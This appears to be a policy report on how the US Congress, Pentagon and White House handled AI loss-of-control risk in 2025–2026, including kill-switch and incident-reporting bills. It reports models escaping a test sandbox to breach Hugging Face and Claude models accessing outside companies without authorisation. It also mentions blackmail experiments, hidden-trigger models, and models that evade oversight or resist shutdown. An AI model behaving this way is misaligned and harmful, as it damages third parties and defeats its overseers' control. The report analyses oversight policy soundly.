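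Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark whether the blackmail experiment should worry him. Clark said no, because AI companies were doing this research and publishing it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave well for six months before changing. Clark confirmed that researchers had built models with such hidden triggers. He estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check a single model for them, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

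In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi supported publishing the research but pointed out that publication was no reason to worry less about its findings. He thought most of the hearing was rhetoric that took the importance of beating China for granted, though he saw signs that some members were beginning to understand the larger problem.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, raised the prospect that AI systems might soon do their own research and development, sometimes in ways that people could not control. He asked how the United States could use this while keeping it from China, and what red line the Chinese must not cross. Clark answered that nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail, so the country had to solve the safety problems or "you will lose the race". Beall put the red line at a system that could build its successors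 and "take control of its own destiny". Moran had asked for a limit on China, but an American company could cross Beall's line just as easily. Moran accepted Beall's answer, then repeated that the United States had to win.

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, moved furthest from the competition frame. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she asked for written answers, and the witnesses did not discuss the question in front of the committee.

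Other members heard the same testimony and concluded that the United States should hurry. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Torres was treating Beall's second race like the first, on the assumption that the winner could control what it built.

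Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether getting safety right would slow the country down. Clark compared AI to cars, which sell better because they have seat belts and airbags, and said he had seen no trade-off so far. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist and the third witness, disagreed. Asked whether too much attention to safety could reduce speed, he said, "Absolutely." thezvi largely agreed with Clark about current models, because businesses want software they can trust, but expected much harder trade-offs later. Clark's comparison works best for dangers that customers notice. A company gains fewer sales from delaying a launch to test for something a model might do inside the company's own laboratory.

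Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, also raised the suspicion about advocates' connections that Politico had reported in 2023. She mentioned Anthropic staff with past roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration, and asked how the company managed conflicts of interest. Clark replied that Anthropic had a simple goal, to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". For someone in his position, talking about winning the race was also a way to show loyalty.

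When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed mandatory outside verification for some high-risk uses, Clark said it was too early because government and industry first had to agree on the tests. He hoped they would do so within a year, before the arrival of the "powerful AI" he expected in late 2026 or early 2027.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack and had deliberately relaxed their usual safeguards. It ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from outside systems.

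*OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the models found several vulnerabilities and used them to reach the internet. It says they then combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to get into the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's live service. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on the same website, adds that they roamed the internet for four days, got into at least four publicly available services with exposed logins, and targeted a customer of another AI company.

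Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. A contractor had mistakenly given those models internet access, so they had not broken out of their test environment.

OpenAI had told its models to look for ways to exploit computer systems, so the incident does not show that they would attack someone without such an instruction. The models did, however, ignore the boundary of the test. People stopped them, as in AISI's July test, so this was not a loss of control. A sceptic could reasonably call it a failure of laboratory security, although that security failed because the models defeated it.

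After this, it was much harder to tell Congress that the danger was remote. In 2023, Murdick had thought there was time before anything like Skynet. In 2025, Clark could still say that the worst behaviour had appeared only in experiments, and told Dunn not to worry because companies were running them. A year later, a company's own test caused the harm. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would let the government shut down AI systems. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), called the danger "no longer theoretical".

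Lieu's published text of the bill is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so the incident did not inspire the bill itself. The news gave the sponsors a better argument for the bill, but the draft does not fit the incident very well.

### Who would act?

The main bills put loss of control in the hands of four different parts of government.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would act | Main power or duty | Status in late November 2026 |
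|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department | Compulsory testing of advanced AI | Not enacted |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Rep. Moran (R) | Commerce Department | Reports from developers within seven days | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Department of Homeland Security | Orders to slow or shut down a system | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
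| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders (I) and Rep. Casar (D) | A new cabinet-level agency | Permanent ban, and a pause until rules exist | Announced on 3 September |

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote their bill ten months before the Hugging Face incident. It would require developers to join a testing programme at the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The bill defines loss of control very broadly, but this does less harm in a law about testing than it would in one about emergency shutdowns, because a false alarm would lead to more research.

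### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to a company that sells access to an AI system if training the system took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security, acting through the director of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to reconsider these definitions every year.

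Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts. They would also have 15 days to report any of the following incidents:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
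- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last category includes disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights. An incident can qualify even if it causes no damage and control is regained without difficulty. Officials could therefore act on an early sign of trouble, but they could also treat a fairly ordinary software fault as an emergency.

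After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order a response in proportion to the incident, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to obey at once. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. It could also go to a federal appeals court. These limits make the power less exceptional than the powers that worried the Copenhagen School, although a court might rule long after a shutdown had harmed customers.

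The fine for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day, and the fine for other violations would be up to $2 million. A $20 million fine would be nearly 15 times the average daily income from the system for a company that only just reached the revenue threshold, and a little over a third of the daily income of a company earning $20 billion a year.

The bill would probably not have covered the incident that its sponsors used to promote it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test. The model was also unreleased, and the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. A lawyer could argue that the attack was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment",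 which the models had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and this argument would not address the model being unreleased. The exclusion of unreleased models is a serious gap, since companies usually have their most capable systems in the laboratory before releasing them.

A shutdown order also has practical limits. It can stop a model on the developer's servers, but not copies of its weights on someone else's. Fifteen days is also a long time to wait for a report, given that OpenAI's models were loose for four days. CISA might also lack the staff for the job. Tokuda said at the China committee's hearing that the agency had been facing the loss of about 1,000 positions, a third of its workforce.

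Lieu's office said the bill would also fix a problem from June, when the Commerce Department resorted to export controls to cut off access to new Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The office called this an awkward use of the law. But a dangerous ability alone would not trigger the bill. If a model could hack a power station but did only what its operators wanted, Homeland Security would have no incident to act on under the bill.

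In the announcement, supporters framed the bill in several ways. Beall wrote that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that the measure would let American AI accelerate. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, models that had tried to copy themselves, and the need to guarantee American leadership. Connor Leahy of ControlAI said the government must be able to shut down systems that threaten national security, but that more work was needed on the risk of human extinction. A shutdown switch is easy to support because it leaves open whether anyone should ever build superintelligence.

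Foreign governments may like it less, since an American official who can switch off a model can switch it off for users everywhere. The day before Lieu introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats to push back against talk of an American technology "kill switch".

### Incident reports

Moran's other bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require some AI developers to report dangers to the government. Under the bill's text, dated 23 June, the Commerce Department would decide which models could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Their developers would have seven days to report a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and abilities that could help with major cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. If the danger were imminent or continuing,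 the department would have to tell congressional leaders and certain committee chairs within 48 hours. Fines could reach $2 million per violation per day.

Under Moran's bill, one reportable event is a model showing, without prompting, that it can automate or greatly speed up AI research, if this could have serious consequences for national security or public safety. Moran had asked about this capability at the China committee's hearing a year earlier, when he wanted a red line for Beijing. His bill places the reporting duty on developers whose models the Commerce Department designates, including American developers. This is some evidence that the testimony, or further conversations like it, had changed how he saw the problem. Beall endorsed the bill, saying that Moran was leading "a new vanguard of AI policy in the Republican Party", according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting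 Act* (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran).

This bill handles tests more carefully than the AI Kill Switch Act. A developer does not have to report evasive behaviour if a test was designed solely to produce it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour is not evidence of how the model would act in production. But the developer must report serious hacking ability wherever it appears. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face if the Commerce Department had already designated the model.

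Near misses, where luck or someone outside the company prevented serious harm, also count. Within weeks, something similar happened in AISI's July test, when a human maintainer rejected the malicious code that Mythos 5 had submitted.

Companies would get legal protection in exchange for candour. No government could use a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, although agencies could still use the information to deal with the danger. Alstott recommended a similar safe harbour to the Senate in 2023. The reports would also be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so the public might not learn of an incident unless the company or an official disclosed it.

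### A ban on superintelligence

According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for outlawing superintelligence when he and Greg Casar announced their proposed ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) described the legislation as "forthcoming", although MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced it the same day. The legislation would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules, and would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

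*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Most people would call that AGI, and read literally, it might already cover some current models. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Like ControlAI's British bill, this definition describes a threat to the state, but treats the fall of the government as one step in a larger catastrophe.

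Sanders also cast AI companies as an opponent, which the security framing usually doesn't do. His announcement said the law would stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". In this account, the companies are themselves a political problem, and a government that protected them as national champions would make it worse. The message is likely to appeal more to the left than to Republicans on the China committee. Neither sponsor is a Republican, whereas Lieu's and Hawley's bills each have sponsors from both parties.

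On the day of the announcement, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a far milder bill in response to the same fears. Common Dreams reported that their Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

### The prospects for a law

Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Congress had not agreed on any general framework for AI when Lieu introduced his bill. Members disagree much more openly about whether federal rules should override state rules than about loss of control, which is not the main obstacle to agreement.

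That dispute affects the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines risk to include a model "evading control" of its developer or user. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and undergo independent audits every year. The frameworks would cover a company's internal use of its models, which could help address the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed.

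As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own duties on matters such as audits and incident reports. Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that states could not exceed. On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary under which state laws offering more protection would remain in force, but she had not released the text by the end of the month.

Lieu has more influence than he did in July. On 18 November, House Democrats, who will control the House from January, elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. He wants his bill to pass in the final weeks of the current Congress. If it doesn't, it will lapse like every other unfinished bill, and he will have to reintroduce it. Members who want a surer route can try to attach their proposals to the NDAA, the defence law that Congress passes every year.

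## What has the Pentagon been asked to do about loss of control?

Congress has used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to make the Pentagon consider AI that people might not be able to control. The act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, created a committee of senior defence officials to prepare for AI more advanced than any that exists. The committee has to consider whether humans could override such systems, although the provision does not contain the words "loss of control". Some proposals for the fiscal 2027 act address loss of control more directly. Meanwhile, President Trump has told the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

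### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the law gave the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its two chairs are the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces. Other members include the deputy heads of the military services and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the report, except for any classified annex. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

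The full text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) lists six duties, which serve three purposes:

| Purpose | What the committee must do |
|---|---|
| Adopting advanced AI | Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing future systems, including AGI; forecast the technology; study its effects on military networks and commanders; set goals and estimate resources |
| Keeping up with rivals | Assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI; find ways to defend against it |
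| Keeping humans in control | Propose guardrails that maintain "appropriate human decision making"; assess whether humans can override AI |

Human control accounts for the smallest share of the tasks. Both tasks in the last row are part of a single duty to develop a strategy for adopting AI. The committee must assess whether people can override a system, but the section does not require the Pentagon to preserve that ability or to reject a system that lacks it. The guardrails need only maintain human decisions "to the extent practical", so a commander could argue that some decisions must be made too quickly for people to make them. However, the policy on future systems must cover "risk mitigation", which is broad enough to let the committee study models that evade oversight.

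Much of the law's wording comes from the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced in July 2025. But most of the language about human control came later.

| | Rounds's bill | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AGI, with a definition | AI "more advanced than any existing", including AGI, with no definition of AGI |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical, to maintain human decisions and prevent misuse |
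| Human override | Not mentioned | Part of the strategy |
| Rivals | Their progress "towards the goal of achieving" AGI | Their uses of AI, including "any pursuit" of AGI |
| Money | Options include purchase commitments and loan guarantees | "Broad resource requirements" |
| Meetings | No rule | At least one every three months |

Rounds had written a plan for acquiring AGI and countering rivals who had it. Congress kept both aims and added risk mitigation and human override. It dropped the assumption that rivals were trying to build AGI, as well as Rounds's suggestions for unusual ways to pay for the technology.

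Rounds defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, but the law doesn't define it. This could cause trouble, because Pentagon officials can decide for themselves whether AGI is decades away or has already arrived. The broader scope partly makes up for this, because the committee has to plan for very advanced systems whether or not anyone calls them AGI. DefenseScoop's headline, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, still used the term "artificial general intelligence", although legislators had removed it from the committee's name.

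### Has the committee met?

*The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, reports no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had established the committee or that the committee had met (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since the law does not require it to announce either event. The report due in January may be the first public evidence of any work.

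Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could force a sprawling department to plan for AGI, as similar committees have done for software and autonomous systems. But Congress gave it no staff or budget. It might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and its busy members may send subordinates who have less power to settle disagreements. After January, it will have 11 months left with nothing further to deliver.

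Pressure from Congress could help. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to have officials brief congressional staff on the plans within 60 days. Banks suggested topics on AI competition with China. If legislators ask only about China, the committee will have little reason to spend its few meetings on human override.

### Two meanings of "control"

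The law includes human override in an assessment of how AI will affect military commanders. Defence texts tend to mix two kinds of control in this way. One is command authority, which covers who decides to use force and who answers for the decision. The other is control of the AI itself, which is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an advanced system, whatever its use.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, deals mainly with command authority. It requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using a weapon. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that this does not require manual control of the weapon. A person can study the surroundings and decide to launch a weapon, which may then operate on its own.

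Either kind of control can fail while the other holds. Suppose a ship's defensive gun chooses which incoming missiles to shoot, within limits the captain sets, and stops when told to. The crew has control of the AI, although a critic of autonomous weapons may think people should approve each shot. Now suppose a model that writes software for the Pentagon disables the program monitoring it and copies itself to another network. This is much closer to what AI researchers mean by loss of control, but a policy on the use of force would not help because no weapon is involved.

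The two also need different tests. To protect command authority, testers can check that trained operators understand the controls and that records show who gave each order. To protect control of the AI, they must also test whether the system would deceive its operators or interfere with a shutdown. An off switch serves both purposes, but only if the system doesn't interfere with it. Command authority therefore depends on control of the AI, but a system that obeys perfectly can still carry out an unlawful order.

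### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum, cancelling his instruction to test frontier models for autonomous malicious behaviour. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the replacement as a shift from prioritising cautious governance to prioritising speed of adoption.

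Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists the memorandum's four headings as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Hegseth had 120 days to revise purchasing procedures so that the Pentagon could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. He had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which he must review every year. The revised policy must ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

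The memorandum uses both meanings of control. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that systems in use must be "robust, steerable, controllable", a requirement that could justify tests for deception or resistance to shutdown. The chain of command, however, concerns authority among people. Trump signed the memorandum a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military uses of its AI, and it directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. In that context, an AI system that respects the chain of command is probably one whose supplier cannot veto a commander's lawful order, though such a system could still mislead the commander.

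Observers read the memorandum differently. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a more careful turn in the administration's policy and gave the rogue behaviour of advanced models as one reason for it. He pointed to the memorandum's demand for rigorous testing and its ban on unlawful surveillance of citizens. The privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does require testing, but the passage Klare quotes lists qualities such as confidentiality, reliability and availability. These are standard computer-security goals, and a system could meet them all while pursuing aims its operators did not intend.

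Before Trump signed, Hegseth had already written in his January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If he meant alignment in the sense AI researchers use, he was accepting some risk of misbehaving systems in exchange for speed.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft NDAA that would write much of the policy on autonomous weapons into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted it. Directive 3000.09 has never clearly defined "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Senate draft spells out some of what this requires:

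- human operators can supervise a system and intervene or stop it
- fail-safe mechanisms allow people to take manual control
- the system records the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could record early signs that a system is escaping control as well as ordinary faults. A separate section, from a bill by Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon assess whether AI is weakening essential military skills. This is relevant to passive loss of control, because people who can no longer do a job without AI will find it hard to override the AI's decisions. At the same time, the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems.

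The House version is much less demanding. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, compared with 90 days in Trump's memorandum. The new policy would have to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending any use of force. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, though she finds the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate more rigid.

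On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed tougher rules in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Her bill would prohibit autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as local defence against incoming attacks under human supervision. The Pentagon could field other kinds only if Congress approved each one. The bill would also bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, which the Senate committee's draft does not do.

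Gillibrand's proposal would also require companies that supply the Pentagon with frontier models to report a model's attempt to steal its own weights within 72 hours, and to report deceptive behaviour, "unauthorized autonomous action" or progress towards automated AI research within seven days. The reporting clause covers any model the company has developed or trained, not just those it sells to the Pentagon. Read literally, that would include unreleased models, which the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. But companies without a Pentagon contract would not have to report.

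Only Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, named loss of control directly. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), submitted to the House defence bill on 23 June, would require the Pentagon to review catastrophic risks from its use of advanced AI, including systems that "resist shutdown or evade oversight" and that people cannot reliably contain. The review would cover weapons that choose targets without meaningful human control separately, and the amendment would leave Directive 3000.09 unchanged. It therefore separates the two meanings of control more clearly than most defence texts do.

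The amendment would then bar the Pentagon from spending money on certain systems. One ban covers advanced AI if the defence secretary finds that it poses "an unacceptable risk to human control". Another applies regardless of the secretary's judgement and covers advanced AI that shows it can resist shutdown, evade oversight, materially deceive the people in charge of it or copy itself without permission. It also covers AI that could do so after "reasonably foreseeable" use or modification.

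This second ban would be very broad. Its definition of "advanced" includes any system whose training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, a thousandth of the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The ban would probably have kept the Pentagon from using the OpenAI and Anthropic models that attacked outsiders during tests that summer, and perhaps most frontier models. Foushee's supporters could reasonably say that a system capable of resisting shutdown should not be in a military network. A defence official would answer that rivals would keep using such systems, so the ban would conflict with almost everything else the Pentagon has been told to do.

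Congress had not finished the law by mid-November. The House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The full Senate had still not passed a version in October, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House version with the Senate committee's draft.

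| Proposal | Kind of control | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Senate rules on autonomous weapons | Mainly command authority | In the Senate committee's draft |
| House order to update the directive | Command authority | In the House committee's version; the House passed its bill in July |
| Gillibrand's bill | Both | Separate bill; the Senate draft omits its ban on nuclear targeting by AI |
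| Foushee's amendment | Both, mainly control of the AI | Submitted to the House Rules Committee; adoption unconfirmed |

The proposals that have advanced furthest concern weapons, on which the Pentagon already has a policy that Congress can tighten. Legislators would have to create most of the rules on control of the AI from scratch, including a way to test whether the AI is under control.

### Who would do the work?

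The Pentagon may lack the people to carry out even its existing duties. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) oversees Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of the programme. As of February, the CDAO had filled only three of its 10 authorised Responsible AI posts, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation.

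The armed services and defence agencies carry out much of the programme themselves, so the staffing figure covers only part of the Pentagon's capacity. GAO asked 10 of these bodies about one use of AI each and found problems there too. Four said no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases cannot represent the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February, but without continuous monitoring, the Pentagon would probably be slow to notice a system evading its operators.

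GAO's findings also suggest that the new steering committee could stop meeting regularly. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's existing council for coordinating Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The council still has no charter that sets how often it must meet. The steering committee has such a rule and much more senior members, but those members have even more competing demands on their time.

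The meaning of Responsible AI has also changed. Hegseth's January strategy says that the Pentagon should use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That makes a supplier's restrictions a defect, and fully staffing the programme would not necessarily produce more research on systems that resist human control.

There would be a similar shortage of staff to carry out the Senate's rules, which rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered that office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later partly recovered, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

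Some officials do take the danger seriously. In a survey that DiMolfetta reported in September 2026 (*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*), dozens of current and former officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the Defense Department or still did. The Pentagon has also accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the programme's staffing needs.

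## What did the White House do once it treated frontier AI as a security problem?

In 2025, the Trump administration removed the reporting requirements that Biden had placed on AI companies. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model so good at hacking that several of Trump's senior officials wanted to vet such systems before release. Over the next six months, officials who wanted more control over AI companies mainly cited national security, while those who wanted less warned that the US could lose its lead over China.

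| Date in 2026 | Event | Framing that prevailed | Legal force for AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Trump called off the signing of an order on vetting frontier models | Competition | None |
| 2 June | Trump signed a narrower order | Security on the subject, competition on the terms | None; its deadlines apply to agencies |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models | Security | Compulsory, with immediate effect |
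| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on conditions | A compromise | Controls can return if Anthropic breaks its promises |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a safety accord | Competition | None |
| 15 October | A task force led by the intelligence director held its first meeting | Unsettled | None so far |

### Mythos and the Treasury

Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic announced in April, was very good at finding software flaws, which can be either repaired or used to break in. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to selected organisations, mainly so they could strengthen their defences. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that the programme, Project Glasswing, included banks and large technology companies, and that Anthropic had added another 150 organisations by early June.

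Economic officials were among the first to react. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that in early April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about Mythos and similar models. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* links his concern partly to threats to payment networks, and credits him with steering the administration away from its hands-off approach. Although Bessent was one of the officials pushing for oversight, his rhetoric was compatible with a race against China. He said he was trying to balance "innovation and safety" so that the country could "maintain our lead" over China.

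By early May, the White House was considering a working group on AI and a government review of new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). Two days after that report, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that models that might create vulnerabilities should be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Drug companies need the FDA's approval before they can sell a new medicine. A similar rule for AI would have been much stricter than the Biden rule Trump had abolished, which only required developers to report their tests.

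Mythos was only one reason for the change. Klare quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying in February that "the political winds have shifted in our direction", mostly because AI was becoming more capable. But Mythos gave officials a specific danger to act on, which was misuse. They worried more about criminals and foreign hackers getting hold of such a model than about what it might do by itself.

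Officials who agreed on the danger still competed over who should deal with it. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) describes a turf clash in which Bessent complained that a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly.

### From 90 days to 30

Several technology companies had planned to send executives to the Oval Office on 21 May to watch Trump sign the order. He cancelled the event because he disliked parts of the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". The previous week he had taken technology executives to a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, according to Fortune (2026).

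David Sacks, who still advised Trump after leaving his post as White House AI "czar", was involved shortly before the cancellation. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* adds that Trump was not keen on the order either. He signed another version on 2 June without a ceremony.

An outline of the earlier order asked companies to give the government access to their models for 90 days before public release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The signed order asks for up to 30 days. Both versions were voluntary, though some people involved in the negotiations wanted compulsory testing. Sacks secured the shorter period and the voluntary terms. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pushed for a clause against compulsory licensing.

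The White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The government can help choose those partners, so that organisations such as utilities and banks have time to strengthen their defences.

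Biden's 2023 order used a public threshold, based mainly on the computing power used to train a model. The new threshold is based on what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger because a smaller model may be better at hacking than a larger one. But the new threshold is classified, so outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary process but called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent". He feared that the government could use that discretion against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

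The vetting process covers only hacking, while Biden's order had also named biological weapons and the evasion of human control as dangers. Another section of Trump's order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". That section treats the agent as a criminal's tool. Prosecutors would have more trouble if an agent broke into a company against its developer's wishes, as happened several times that summer, because American hacking law generally requires intent.

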